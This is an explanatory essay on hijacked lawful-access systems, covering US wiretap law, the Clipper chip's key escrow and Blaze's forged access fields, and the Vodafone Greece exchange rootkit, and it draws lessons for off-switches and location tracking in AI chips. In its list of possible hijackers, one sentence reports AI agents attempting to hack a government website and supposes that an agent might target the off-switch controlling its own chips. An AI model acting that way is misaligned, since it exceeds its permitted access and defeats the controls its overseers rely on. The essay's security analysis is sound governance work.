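# Hijacked wiretap systems and what they imply for AI chip off-switches and tracking

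## Built-in access and remote off-switches: the basic ideas

Exceptional access is a built-in way for an authorized third party, usually a government, to reach a system or its data without the user's cooperation. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a critique by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, traces the phrase to a 1996 report of the US National Academy of Sciences, which used it for situations outside "the intended bounds of the original transaction". For example, a detective listening to a phone call is outside what the two callers agreed to. The most familiar kind of exceptional access is lawful interception, the equipment and procedures a phone or internet company uses to carry out a court-ordered wiretap. *Lawful Interception*, an overview from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes it as a security process in which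 the company collects private communications and passes them to law enforcement.

Governments have required or promoted such access on the promise that only authorized people would use it. That promise has a mixed history. In the 1990s the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access, but eventually gave it up. In 2004–05 intruders used a Greek mobile network's wiretap software to spy on its customers. In 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into American phone companies.

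Some researchers and policymakers now want similar controls in AI chips, the specialized data-center processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. An off-switch is any mechanism that lets a party other than the owner stop such a chip from working. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why chips attract regulators: a large AI project needs thousands of them, which makes it hard to hide, and a few companies dominate key steps of their manufacture. Data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to copy and share. The paper lists remote enforcement through hardware among the possible tools and the centralization of power among the risks.

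### An ordinary wiretap, step by step

Investigators in an American criminal case normally need a judge's approval to start a wiretap. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* requires them to apply in writing and under oath. The application must describe the suspected offense, the phone line, the kind of conversation they expect to hear and, if known, the suspect's identity. It must also explain why ordinary methods have failed or would be too dangerous, and disclose earlier applications involving the same people. In federal cases, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance—Title III Orders*, a manual page last updated in 2018, also requires a supervising attorney other than the one submitting the application to review and sign it. A central office in the department then reviews it.

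The judge decides whether to permit a wiretap. The judge must find probable cause that someone is committing a serious crime listed in the law, that the tap will pick up communications about it, and that the line is linked to the crime or the suspect. The suspect takes no part in the decision. An order lasts at most thirty days, and each extension needs a new application and the same findings. Judges can grant many extensions in a row, and one federal drug wiretap that ended in 2025 ran for 330 days on ten of them. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, judges authorized 1,735 wiretaps that year. The average tap ran for 47 days and cost about $93,000.

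The carrier acts next. It has the power to switch the tap on but does not see the investigators' case, because the court sends it a separate, redacted order to assist. The U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) also requires both lawful authorization and the active intervention of a carrier employee before a tap on the carrier's switching premises may start. A police officer with a valid order therefore still needs someone at the phone company to act on it.

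ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI); Requirements of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021), a technical standard that countries can choose to adopt, describes how a target's communications get from the carrier to the police. The carrier's equipment copies only what the warrant covers, including data about who contacted whom, when and from where. The copy goes through a "handover interface", the controlled connection between carrier and police, to a monitoring facility designated in the warrant. The carrier may not listen in or keep a permanent recording.

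US law limits how the police can collect and use the content of a wiretap. They must keep the interception of unrelated conversations to a minimum. When the order expires, they must make the recordings available to the judge, who has them sealed and decides who keeps them. Within ninety days, the judge normally notifies the people named in the order, and a defendant can ask the court to exclude anything the police obtained outside the order's terms. In an emergency, such as an immediate danger of death or certain conspiracies, specially designated officers may start a tap without an order but must apply for one within 48 hours.

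This division of power is careful, but most of it consists of legal procedures that begin only when somebody applies for an order. An intruder who activates a tap directly bypasses the judge, the thirty-day limit and the later notice to the target. Some of the technical requirements even help the intruder. ETSI requires taps to be undetectable, both to the people talking and to unauthorized staff, including those who run the underlying computers, and it requires as few employees as possible to be involved. These rules are sensible for lawful taps, but they hide unlawful ones equally well. The standard's main remedy is to require a tamper-proof record of every activation, including unauthorized ones. The record can include the target, the times, the operator and a reference to the warrant, but national rules decide how much of this it must contain.

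### What CALEA requires of carriers

Courts could already order a phone company to help with a wiretap before 1994. CALEA requires carriers to be ready in advance, by making sure that their equipment can do four things:

- isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, to the exclusion of everyone else's;
- isolate call-identifying information, such as the numbers a subscriber dials and receives calls from;
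- deliver both in a form that the government can carry to a site away from the carrier's premises;
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of other people's communications and the secrecy of the tap.

So the capability has to cover every subscriber, although judges authorized fewer than two thousand criminal wiretaps in 2025. Equipment makers have to supply the necessary features at a reasonable charge, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. The Act originally applied to telephone companies, but in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, extended it to broadband providers with their own networks and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone system.

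CALEA also has limits that the Clipper proposal lacked. It does not let police agencies dictate a design or ban a product. A carrier does not have to decrypt what its customers encrypt unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. As a result, police often cannot read the encrypted messages they intercept. In 2025, they encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of them, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

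The Act's section on security is a single sentence, the one about lawful authorization and an employee's intervention, and there is disagreement about how much protection it requires carriers to give the tapping system. In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon break-ins, the FCC ruled that this sentence obliges carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. It argued that guarding the switch alone is no use, because an attacker can enter through a corporate computer or an outside vendor and move from there to the surveillance system. EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, backed the ruling, arguing that CALEA forbids unauthorized interception as well as enabling authorized interception.

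Ten months later, under new leadership, the agency reversed itself. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) holds that the sentence covers only interception "within its switching premises" and only communications in transit, and that the agency cannot enforce the statute directly without first making rules. The order relies instead on cooperation with carriers, which had agreed to patch equipment faster and tighten access controls. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a senator objected that these carriers had failed to detect the hacks and had supplied no evidence that they had removed the intruders.

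The narrower reading is closer to the Act's wording, but it doesn't address the technical argument, and according to the FCC's own order, the attackers got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. As the FCC now reads it, CALEA requires carriers to build the tapping capability but not to secure the network around it, though they still have security duties under other laws. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a bipartisan Senate bill would add best practices and independent certification, both voluntary.

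### Signing keys, firmware and attestation

A carrier's employee handles a wiretap, but an AI chip may sit in a foreign data center whose owner has strong reasons to ignore instructions. The chip's own circuits and software therefore have to check whether an instruction is genuine. Most proposals rely on three existing technologies.

A signing key is a secret number that lets its holder issue commands, software or licenses that devices accept as genuine. The holder feeds a message and the key into a mathematical procedure, which produces a signature that fits only that message. Each signing key is paired with a public number that anyone may know. A device that stores the public number can use it to check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has been changed. Calculating the secret number from the public one should be infeasible, so the chip's maker can put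 the public number into every chip and keep the secret number in a vault.

The check proves only that somebody with the secret number signed the message. It does not prove who that was, or whether a court, a ministry or the company's board had approved. A thief with a copy of the number therefore has the same power over the chips as the maker.

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip or device, and the manufacturer can usually update it after the sale. A well-protected chip installs an update only if it carries the manufacturer's signature. This keeps out tampered software, but it also lets whoever can sign firmware change how the chip behaves. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes using firmware updates to add a licensing requirement to existing AI chips. The chips would need to verify firmware signatures and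 have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. They would also need "rollback protection", which stops an owner from escaping the license by reinstalling an old firmware version that has a known security flaw but still carries a genuine signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one possible form of license, a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows.

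Attestation is a signed report in which a chip proves its identity and the software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a specification from the internet standards body IETF, divides the job between three roles. The "attester" is the device, which produces evidence about itself. A "verifier" compares that evidence with a policy, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. A bank's computer, for example, might refuse to transact with a machine that is not in a known good state. For an AI chip, the evidence could be a short digital fingerprint of its firmware, signed with a key stored inside the chip, and the verifier would check that fingerprint against a list of approved versions. An attacker could extract the chip's key and write false reports in its name, or take control of the verifier and pass a doctored chip or fail an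 unmodified one.

### What a hijacker can do, and who it might be

In a hijack, someone uses an access or control mechanism that was not built for them. The hijacker can read what should be secret, stop what should run, or falsify what the system records. These actions violate confidentiality, availability and integrity, respectively, the three properties that security engineers try to protect.

Wiretap systems mainly risk the first harm, and an intruder can read more than the conversations. Chinese agents who hacked into Google read its database of surveillance targets, as Abelson and colleagues note, presumably to find out whom the Americans were watching. A hijacked off-switch causes the second harm. The owner of the chips would notice at once, whereas a wiretap intruder can go undetected for months because nothing breaks. But noticing early helps little if a single signed command can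 halt every chip that accepts the same key. Tracking systems run the first and third risks, because an intruder could learn where a country keeps its computing power or make a smuggled chip appear to be in its registered data center. The categories overlap, since a wiretap intruder who deletes the log is also falsifying records, and a stolen firmware key could be used to cause all three harms.

The possible hijackers differ in what they want and in how they would get in:

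- Foreign intelligence services have the money and patience for long intrusions, and a list of wiretap targets tells them which of their spies have been found out.
- Criminals could hold switched-off chips for ransom, and they do go after police systems: in September 2026 Nextgov reported that a group called ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen FBI data.
- Insiders have no need to break in, since an employee of the organization that holds the keys can misuse them or pass them on.
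- Officials exceeding their authority may use the proper equipment and their own passwords on a target the law does not allow, which makes the activity look routine.
- AI systems have become a practical concern, since software agents can now attempt break-ins themselves: Nextgov reported in the same month that OpenAI agents had tried to hack a government education website, and an agent of that kind might one day go after the switch for the chips it runs on.

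Abelson and colleagues partly explain why a control built for a trusted party may come to be used by others. Every added feature can interact with others and create new flaws, and a feature that works in secret is harder to test. Keys that open everything also attract attackers to the one place that stores them. James Comey, then director of the FBI, argued that the risks are a reason to design access in from the start, since a solution improvised after police ask for access would be worse. He has a point about improvised solutions, but his argument assumes that careful design is enough, and Abelson and colleagues complain that law enforcement had never specified its requirements in enough detail for anyone to check this. Their own evidence from phone networks is also limited. They refer to a "small but troubling number of cases" in which attackers exploited weaknesses related to the access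 requirements.

Security engineers normally protect a very valuable key by storing it offline or splitting it among several holders. Abelson and colleagues argue that both precautions are impractical for police access, because police want it quickly. An emergency stop command for AI chips would face the same pressure for speed, though a license that has to be renewed once a month would face much less.

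## Escrowed keys: the Clipper chip

Key escrow means depositing copies of encryption keys with a third party, who releases them only under legal authority. The US government tried to build a national escrow system around the Clipper chip, which it announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, designed the chip to protect phone calls from everyone except investigators with a wiretap order.

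### Why the government wanted it

In 1992 the phone company AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that fits between a telephone's handset and base and encrypts calls to anyone with the same box. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a public cipher with a 56-bit key that nobody had yet shown they could break. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials worried criminals would buy the box. The NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative chip, and AT&T agreed to recall the DES models and use that chip instead.

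In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the boxes. Sessions, then FBI director, told the National Security Council that it planned to buy 9,000 at about $1,000 each, roughly half the price of the secure phones agencies already used (Sessions 1993, *Clipper Encryption*).

The White House made a broader public case for the chip in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), which described encryption as valuable to businesses and private citizens but also to terrorists and drug dealers. According to the statement, the chip would be voluntary and would offer the public stronger encryption than many products on sale. Police would gain no new legal powers, since they would still need authorization for every wiretap. But officials left open whether they would restrict other encryption if the plan failed, and they declined to say that every American was entitled to an unbreakable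 product.

They could also pressure companies through export controls. US law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed an arms-export license to sell it abroad. Blaze describes Clipper as the carrot to this stick, because companies would be able to export its strong encryption.

In February 1994 the Commerce Department approved the design as a federal standard. The *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), from the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covered unclassified voice, fax and computer data sent over telephone lines. Its use was voluntary, even for federal agencies.

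### The cipher, the unit key and the access field

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher that used the same key to encrypt and decrypt. For each call, the two devices agreed on an 80-bit "session key". An eavesdropper trying to guess it would have faced 2^80 possibilities, more than a trillion trillion.

Five outside experts examined the cipher, Skipjack, at the government's invitation, and their *Skipjack Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) compared it with DES. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer, which multiplies the number of possible keys by 2^24, or about 16 million. If the cost of computing halves every eighteen months, it takes 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before guessing a Skipjack key costs as little as guessing a DES key did in 1993. The reviewers also saw no significant risk of a shortcut. They had only a few weeks and relied heavily on the NSA's own evaluation,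 but none of Clipper's later troubles came from the cipher.

The reviewers concluded that Skipjack would be just as hard to break if everyone knew how it worked. But the NSA had a reason to keep the design secret, because anyone who knew it could build a device that worked with Clipper phones and left out the government's access. For the same reason, the government allowed Skipjack only in tamper-resistant hardware. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) estimated that specialized laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to break into one version of the chip.

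Each chip also had its own permanent 80-bit "unit key", which was the key held in escrow. The government split it between two agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury. It used the "exclusive-or" operation, which compares two strings of bits position by position and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. A computer picked a random 80-bit string as the first component, then calculated the second as the exclusive-or of that string and the unit key. The exclusive-or of the two components gives back the unit key, but either one alone reveals nothing about it. Modern quorum schemes are more flexible versions of this idea.

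Dorothy Denning, who had helped review Skipjack, and Miles Smid, who ran the escrow program at NIST, describe the procedures as they stood in 1994 in *Key Escrowing Today*. They write as insiders and don't assess how well the safeguards would work. Officers from both escrow agencies had to be present in a secure room while a machine programmed the chips, about 120 an hour. If one officer stepped out, everybody left and the officers locked the room. The officers carried the key components back to their agencies on floppy disks in tamper-detecting packages and put them in safes that took two people to open. The components were encrypted, and only the two agencies together could decrypt them.

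The procedures had a weak point in their first step, key generation. The standard called for each agency to generate its component independently, but in the system Denning and Smid describe, a single workstation generated the whole unit key and then split it. The officers then ran a program to erase the traces. NIST conceded that the chip's design did not enforce two-party control and that administrative rules would have to do so.

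The session key changes from call to call, so investigators need a way to get from the escrowed unit key to the session key. The Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) provides it. This is a 128-bit string that each chip produces and sends at the start of an encrypted call. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, lists its parts:

- the 80-bit session key, encrypted with the sending chip's unit key;
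- a 32-bit unit identifier, in effect the chip's serial number;
- a 16-bit checksum, a short number that lets the receiving chip detect alterations.

The chip then encrypts all 128 bits with a "family key" that every compatible chip shares. If E(k, m) stands for the message m encrypted with the key k, and + for joining strings end to end, then:

LEAF = E(family key, identifier + E(unit key, session key) + checksum)

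Someone with the family key can therefore see which chip sent the LEAF, but needs that chip's unit key to get any further.

A user might try to escape escrow by stripping the LEAF out of the call. To prevent this, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a LEAF with the right checksum for that call. The chip could check nothing else, because it did not hold the sender's unit key and so could not decrypt the session key in the LEAF to confirm that it was the real one.

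### A tapped call from start to finish

Suppose federal agents have a court order to tap a suspected drug dealer who uses AT&T's box. The dealer calls a supplier and presses a button. The two boxes negotiate a session key, exchange LEAFs and start encrypting the call. The phone company sends a copy of the call to the agents' monitoring site, as in any wiretap.

The agents cannot understand the call, so they feed it into a "decrypt processor", a PC with a special circuit board. Representatives of two other key holders have already loaded the family key into it from separate disks. The processor uses this key to decrypt the outer layer of the dealer's LEAF and displays the chip's identifier.

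The agents send this identifier to both escrow agencies, with a certificate that gives the tap's legal authority and duration and the serial number of their decrypt processor. A government attorney confirms that the tap is authorized. Under the Attorney General's procedures, the escrow agencies release the key once they have the certificate, without reviewing the case themselves. Two officers from each agency open a safe, copy the component for that one chip and carry it by hand to the monitoring site. They check the processor's serial number, load their disks and enter the order's expiration date.

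The processor combines the components into the unit key, decrypts the session key with it, and decrypts the call with the session key. The dealer's unit key is enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation, because both boxes use the same session key. The agents can then listen almost live and decrypt calls they recorded earlier in the tap. When the order ends, an agent gives a command to erase the unit key. If the escrow agencies receive no confirmation, they alert the Justice Department.

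Denning and Smid expected a later version to erase the unit key automatically and to send the components electronically, with the aim of decrypting calls within two hours of a valid request. The unit key would still have no expiry date. An industry group warned NIST that whoever obtained a unit key could decrypt everything the device had encrypted or ever would. NIST replied that future chips could include technical controls against this.

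### Blaze's forged access fields

Blaze wanted to find out what stopped a person from using Skipjack without a working LEAF. The NSA gave him prototypes of a related product, a plug-in card for encrypting email and files, which he could control with his own software. He fed the card altered LEAFs and recorded which ones it accepted, without attacking the cipher or opening the chip. The card rejected both a LEAF with a single changed bit and a genuine LEAF from an earlier session key.

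The checksum, however, was only 16 bits long, so it had 2^16 = 65,536 possible values. If a user submitted a random 128-bit string as a LEAF, the chip decrypted it with the family key and got another random-looking string. The chance that its checksum was correct was 1 in 65,536. Any card could test LEAFs, including the sender's own, so the sender could try random strings in private until one passed. This took 65,536 attempts on average.

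Blaze measured about 38 milliseconds per attempt, so forging a LEAF would take about 42 minutes. The attempts are easy to divide among cards, and he calculated that sixty cards would need less than 45 seconds. The recipient's card accepts the forged LEAF and decrypts the message as usual. A wiretapper who opens the forged LEAF finds a valid checksum, but the identifier and key are random and useless. Blaze built the attack into a file-encryption program, which worked just like the approved version apart from the delay.

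Two people who both wanted to avoid escrow had an even easier method. The recipient's chip needed a LEAF but could not check where it came from, so the recipient could generate one locally and feed it to the chip, and the sender never had to transmit one. Blaze considered this less damaging to the program than forging a LEAF, because it required both people to modify their software, while a forged LEAF worked even if the recipient had done nothing unusual.

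A 32-bit checksum would have stopped the forgery by raising the average search time on one card to about five years, but the LEAF had no room for it. NIST later explained that the identifier had already grown from 25 to 32 bits to allow for several manufacturers, and that industry had at first opposed any checksum because a transmission error in the LEAF could make the device difficult to use. Companies accepted a checksum only if the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits, which left 16 bits for it. Blaze passed on a colleague's suggestion to make room by leaving 16 bits of the session key out of the LEAF and having the government guess them during each wiretap.

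### The government's answer

The *New York Times* put Blaze's finding on its front page. NIST replied in June 1994 with a statement and a technical fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. NIST said that the attack did not weaken anyone's encryption, and that the delay, which an earlier draft of the paper had put at 28 minutes, made it impractical for phone calls. It also said that the designers had known about the weakness and accepted it, that the finished cards would have extra safeguards, and that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would sooner use a device without escrow or encrypt the call a second time.

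Blaze agreed about phone calls, because the two devices settle on a session key only once the call has begun, so the caller cannot search for a matching LEAF in advance. Denning and Smid add that AT&T's device offered no way to test LEAFs and timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly. The flaw mattered for email and stored files, which the government planned to cover next.

NIST's point about simpler alternatives is correct, but it also counts against Clipper as a whole, because a criminal who can easily buy a different device has no need to defeat Clipper. One industry organization and twenty individuals had already told NIST that criminals were unlikely to use the system. NIST answered only that the administration wanted to make strong encryption widely available and affordable. The plan could work only if escrowed devices became so common that criminals used them without thinking,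 as many do with ordinary phones.

One promised safeguard was a counter that would pause or lock a card after too many faulty LEAFs. Blaze had warned that an adversary who could inject noise into someone's line might trigger it deliberately. The counter, meant to fix a problem with escrow, would then have given strangers a crude off-switch for other people's devices.

### Borrowed access fields

The year after Blaze's paper, the cryptographers Frankel and Yung found problems that a longer checksum would not have solved. For *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, they worked with two actual Clipper chips instead of a prototype card. Their method, which they called "squeezing", reuses another person's LEAF.

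The attacker first holds an encrypted session with an honest user, which gives the attacker both the session key and the honest user's LEAF. The attacker then contacts a third person, using the same session key and LEAF. The LEAF is valid only with its original random starting value, but a Clipper chip chooses its own starting value whenever it encrypts. Frankel and Yung therefore ran the attacker's chip in decryption mode, which accepts a starting value from outside. When they gave it a string of zeros to decrypt, it output the stream of bits that Skipjack would have mixed with a message. The attacker can then mix that stream with a message without using the chip.

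Investigators who intercept this message see the honest user's identifier and ask for that person's unit key. With it they can decrypt both the attacker's message and the honest user's calls. The honest user may come under suspicion, or a criminal may use a misleading identifier as an alibi. The attack is harder when both devices help choose the session key, as AT&T's boxes did, because the third person must then be an accomplice.

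In "self-squeezing", a variant for two accomplices, they agree on a session key and calculate a second key from it with a one-way function, which is infeasible to reverse. They encrypt the conversation with the session key but transmit LEAFs made from the second key. Before decrypting, each of them replaces the incoming LEAF with one that fits the real session key. A wiretapper finds genuine identifiers and valid checksums and obtains the unit keys, but recovers the wrong session key. The conversation looks like noise, and the accomplices can claim they were testing their equipment.

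This works in real time, whatever the length of the checksum, and produces no faulty LEAFs for a counter to detect. It therefore undercuts NIST's assurance that telephone calls were safe from evasion. But two accomplices able to handle keys and LEAFs outside the chip could also have used a different cipher. The advantage of self-squeezing is that they appear to obey the rules. Frankel and Yung thought the designers could have prevented LEAF borrowing by tying each session key to the identities of both devices, but stopping self-squeezing would take stronger authentication.

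### What failed and what nobody tested

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has cited Clipper as a precedent against building off-switches into them, so it matters which part of the system failed. The government could not enforce its access, because users could encrypt calls with the cipher and still deny investigators the key. None of Blaze's methods let an outsider read a call, and he observed that they even made users somewhat safer by removing the LEAF as a possible target. Squeezing did threaten innocent people's privacy, but the people who gained access to their calls were investigators misled by the attacker. No outsider is known to have used the escrow system to listen to anyone.

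Theft of the escrowed keys was the greater fear, and the government shared it. Sessions warned in his briefing that the list of chip keys gave access to every Clipper device and that its compromise "could allow unauthorized access". Blaze later put the growing database of keys first among the plan's fundamental problems. Under the 1994 procedures, a thief would have needed the key components from both agencies, the means to decrypt them, the family key and a tap on the victim's line. Collecting all of these would have been hard for an outsider, but the theft might have been easier for an insider with access to the programming workstation, where the unit keys existed whole.

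We can't tell from Clipper's history how well these defenses would have held. When Denning and Smid published their account in September 1994, the agencies had not released any operational key components, even to investigators. Few people ever used the devices, so a foreign intelligence service had little to gain from stealing the keys. A widely used escrow system would have been a far more attractive target.

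### How the policy lost

Opposition began on the day of the announcement, when a professional association called for a public debate (Banisar, 1993, *CPSR Statement on White House Plan*). NIST then received 320 comments on the proposed standard: 22 from government bodies, 22 from industry organizations and 276 from individuals. Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals were hostile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the 320, so the total overstates the number of independent opinions.

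Two hundred individuals wanted a guarantee that Clipper was not a first step towards banning other encryption, and NIST replied that the administration would not propose such a law. Fifteen of the 22 industry organizations objected to the secret cipher. Nineteen of them, along with seven federal bodies, complained that the government had not announced the details of the escrow system. A member of one of NIST's own advisory boards called the notice "content-free". NIST answered that the choice of escrow agents was up to the Attorney General and separate from a technical standard. This may have been procedurally right, but people still had to judge the standard without knowing who would hold the escrowed keys.

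Most companies stayed away from the chip because they worried about foreign sales and preferred software to special hardware. Only AT&T built a full product around it. *Big Brother Calling*, a 1995 *Wired* review, praised the engineering of the paperback-sized device, but a secure call required two of them, at over $1,000 each. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze's note on a photograph of the device, says that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. The FBI's figure of 9,000 was a planned purchase, not a count of sales. NIST had expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

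Blaze doubts that his attack was what made Clipper fail. Encryption was becoming almost free in software, and Clipper made it require expensive hardware again. The sales record supports his view, because the product that failed to sell was the telephone box, and his forgery was impractical on it.

The administration kept pursuing key escrow, and in 1995 it drafted export rules for software with escrowed keys. The rules limited the keys to 64 bits, partly in case somebody found an easy way to remove the escrow feature. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), "escrow" had come to mean many quite different schemes within three years of Clipper's announcement. Later proposals were called "key recovery". Critics set out the technical risks of these proposals in 1997, and in a new edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow,"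 And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (1998), they wrote that nobody had yet offered a substantive reply.

By the end of the decade the government had given up. It relaxed the export rules, its main leverage, so companies could sell strong encryption in mass-market products without a special license. NIST withdrew the Clipper standard as obsolete in October 2015.

The government's worry in 1993 that encryption would obstruct wiretaps was not foolish, but it took a long time to come true. Blaze noted in 2011 that American police had encountered encryption in only six of the previous year's 3,194 wiretaps and had obtained the evidence in all six. He explained that investigators could usually find the unencrypted messages, or the keys, on a computer. By 2025, according to the federal courts' count, police were failing to read the messages in most of the wiretaps where they encountered encryption.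 That count leaves out anything the police got by searching a phone or computer instead.

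## Dormant wiretap software: Vodafone Greece

Nobody is known to have stolen Clipper's escrowed keys, but ten years later intruders took over wiretap software at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. From August 2004 to March 2005, they tapped the mobile phones of about 100 customers, including Greece's prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis. Ericsson, the Swedish maker of Vodafone's telephone exchanges, had designed the software for court-ordered taps, and Vodafone had never put it into service.

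Investigators know in detail how the taps worked but have not proved who was behind them. The fullest technical account is *The Athens Affair*, by computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007), who read hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

### Two programs, two lists

An exchange is a large computer that connects one phone to another. Ericsson's interception system for its exchanges had two parts. One of them, the remote-control equipment subsystem (RES), tapped calls from inside the exchange. When a tapped phone made or received a call, the RES copied the conversation into a second data stream and sent it to a phone line that the police used.

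Phone company staff request wiretaps through a program called the interception management system (IMS). After receiving a court order, an employee fills in an on-screen form. The IMS records the request and passes it to the RES, which starts the tap.

The IMS lists the taps that somebody has requested, and the RES lists the taps that are running. If the IMS lists three phone numbers and the RES is copying calls from four, nobody has entered an order for the fourth, so that tap is very probably illegal. An auditor can see this by comparing the lists, without knowing anything about the police investigations.

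The comparison can't catch a false order that a dishonest employee enters in the IMS, because the number appears on both lists. It also can't catch a tap that is missing from the exchange's own list, like the ones the intruders ran in Athens.

### Why Vodafone had only the first part

Ericsson began building interception interfaces into its exchanges in 2001 to comply with a European standard, according to BadCyber's *The great Greek wiretapping affair*. Vodafone received the RES in January 2003 as part of a general software upgrade, and a letter from Ericsson that came with the upgrade mentioned it. (The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), a long investigation of the case, puts the delivery a year earlier.)

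The IMS was an optional extra. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006), an operator had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords to activate interception. Ericsson and Vodafone both said that Vodafone had not paid.

Vodafone had little reason to pay, because Greece had not yet issued the presidential decree that would let the authorities order taps through phone companies. American officials wanted this settled before the Athens Olympics of August 2004, according to an investigation by the Greek newspaper Kathimerini, republished in English by Neos Kosmos. The Greek intelligence service could listen only over short distances with its own equipment. The government met the mobile operators in December 2003, but an election in March 2004 delayed the decree. It was not issued until 10 March 2005, two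 days after Vodafone's chief executive had ordered the removal of the intruders' software. Vodafone ordered the rest of the interception system that October.

For two years, Vodafone's exchanges contained a program that could copy any customer's calls but lacked the program that would have recorded who had asked for a tap. Ericsson's activation password kept operators from using a feature they had not bought, but it could not stop someone who was able to rewrite the exchange's software.

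### Rewriting an exchange while it runs

A phone company can't easily shut down an exchange to update it, since that would cut off calls, including emergency calls. Ericsson therefore let engineers change the software while the exchange was running. In 2004 this software consisted of about 1,760 blocks, each with some spare room called a "correction area". To change what a block does, an engineer replaces one of its instructions with a jump to the correction area and puts the new instructions there. For example, "if X happens, do Y" becomes "if X happens, go to the correction area", which holds the instruction to do Z.

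The intruders used the same method. Ericsson officials told the parliamentary committee that the intruders had patched 29 blocks. The patches made the exchange start taps directly through the RES, with no request from the IMS. Investigators found only machine code, so they had to reconstruct an approximation of the original program. The reconstruction came to about 6,500 lines of PLEX, a specialist language for Ericsson's exchanges.

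Mobile phone encryption did not stop the intruders, because it protects a call only between the phone and the nearest base station. Calls travel unencrypted through the operator's core network, where the exchanges are, so the intruders had to take over only a few exchanges.

When the prime minister made or received a call, the exchange set up the same kind of connection as in a lawful wiretap, but it sent the copy of the call to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones instead of to the police. The exchange also sent these "shadow phones", as investigators called them, text messages with the target's location and other details of the call. The shadow phones could easily have passed the conversations on to a recorder, but nobody has found any recordings, and nobody knows how many of the calls the intruders listened to.

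The targets included Karamanlis's wife, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, Greece's EU commissioner and senior naval staff. The intruders also tapped journalists, peace activists, members of civil rights groups and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy.

### Hiding from the engineers

Vodafone's engineers maintained these exchanges regularly, so the intruders had to hide their program and still be able to return and change the list of targets. The intruders stored the target numbers in two areas of memory that belonged to their program and were hidden from the rest of the exchange, and the official register of active taps stayed empty.

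The intruders also altered the exchange's own commands. When an engineer listed the running blocks, the list left out those involved in interception. Before installing an update, engineers normally calculate a checksum for each block to check that the existing software is unchanged. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had also tampered with the checksum command, because the patched blocks apparently passed the check.

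The intruders added a back door so that they could return. If someone typed a harmless command followed by six spaces, the exchange stopped logging commands, suppressed the alarm that this would normally trigger, and accepted interception commands. The intruders also created a new username and password. Software like theirs, which changes a system and conceals the change, is called a rootkit. Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier rootkit on a special-purpose machine such as a telephone exchange.

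### From the Olympics to the first error message

Somebody opened accounts for the first two shadow phones on 6 June 2004, three more on 9 June and the other nine on 4 August. The intruders installed their software in three exchanges between 4 and 10 August, and began entering phone numbers on 9 August, four days before the Olympics opened.

On 28 September, after the Paralympics had also ended, the intruders removed some of the software, but they installed new software less than a week later. The Intercept takes these dates from a report by the independent Hellenic Authority for Communication Security and Privacy (ADAE). In late October the intruders added a fourth exchange but did not use it to monitor anyone.

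They were discovered because of a fault on this fourth exchange. On 24 January 2005 they updated their software, and the update blocked text messages arriving from another mobile operator. The exchange automatically produced a failure report. The errors stopped the next day, but Vodafone had already started looking for the cause, and it asked Ericsson for help.

Ericsson's engineers examined the "dumps", complete copies of its programs and data that an exchange makes at regular intervals. The intruders had altered the commands that engineers typed into the exchange, but these changes had no effect when someone read a dump on another computer. The engineers found the two hidden areas that held the target numbers, and then the rogue program. Older dumps showed when the taps had been active and who had called whom. On 4 March Ericsson told Vodafone that it had found unauthorized software.

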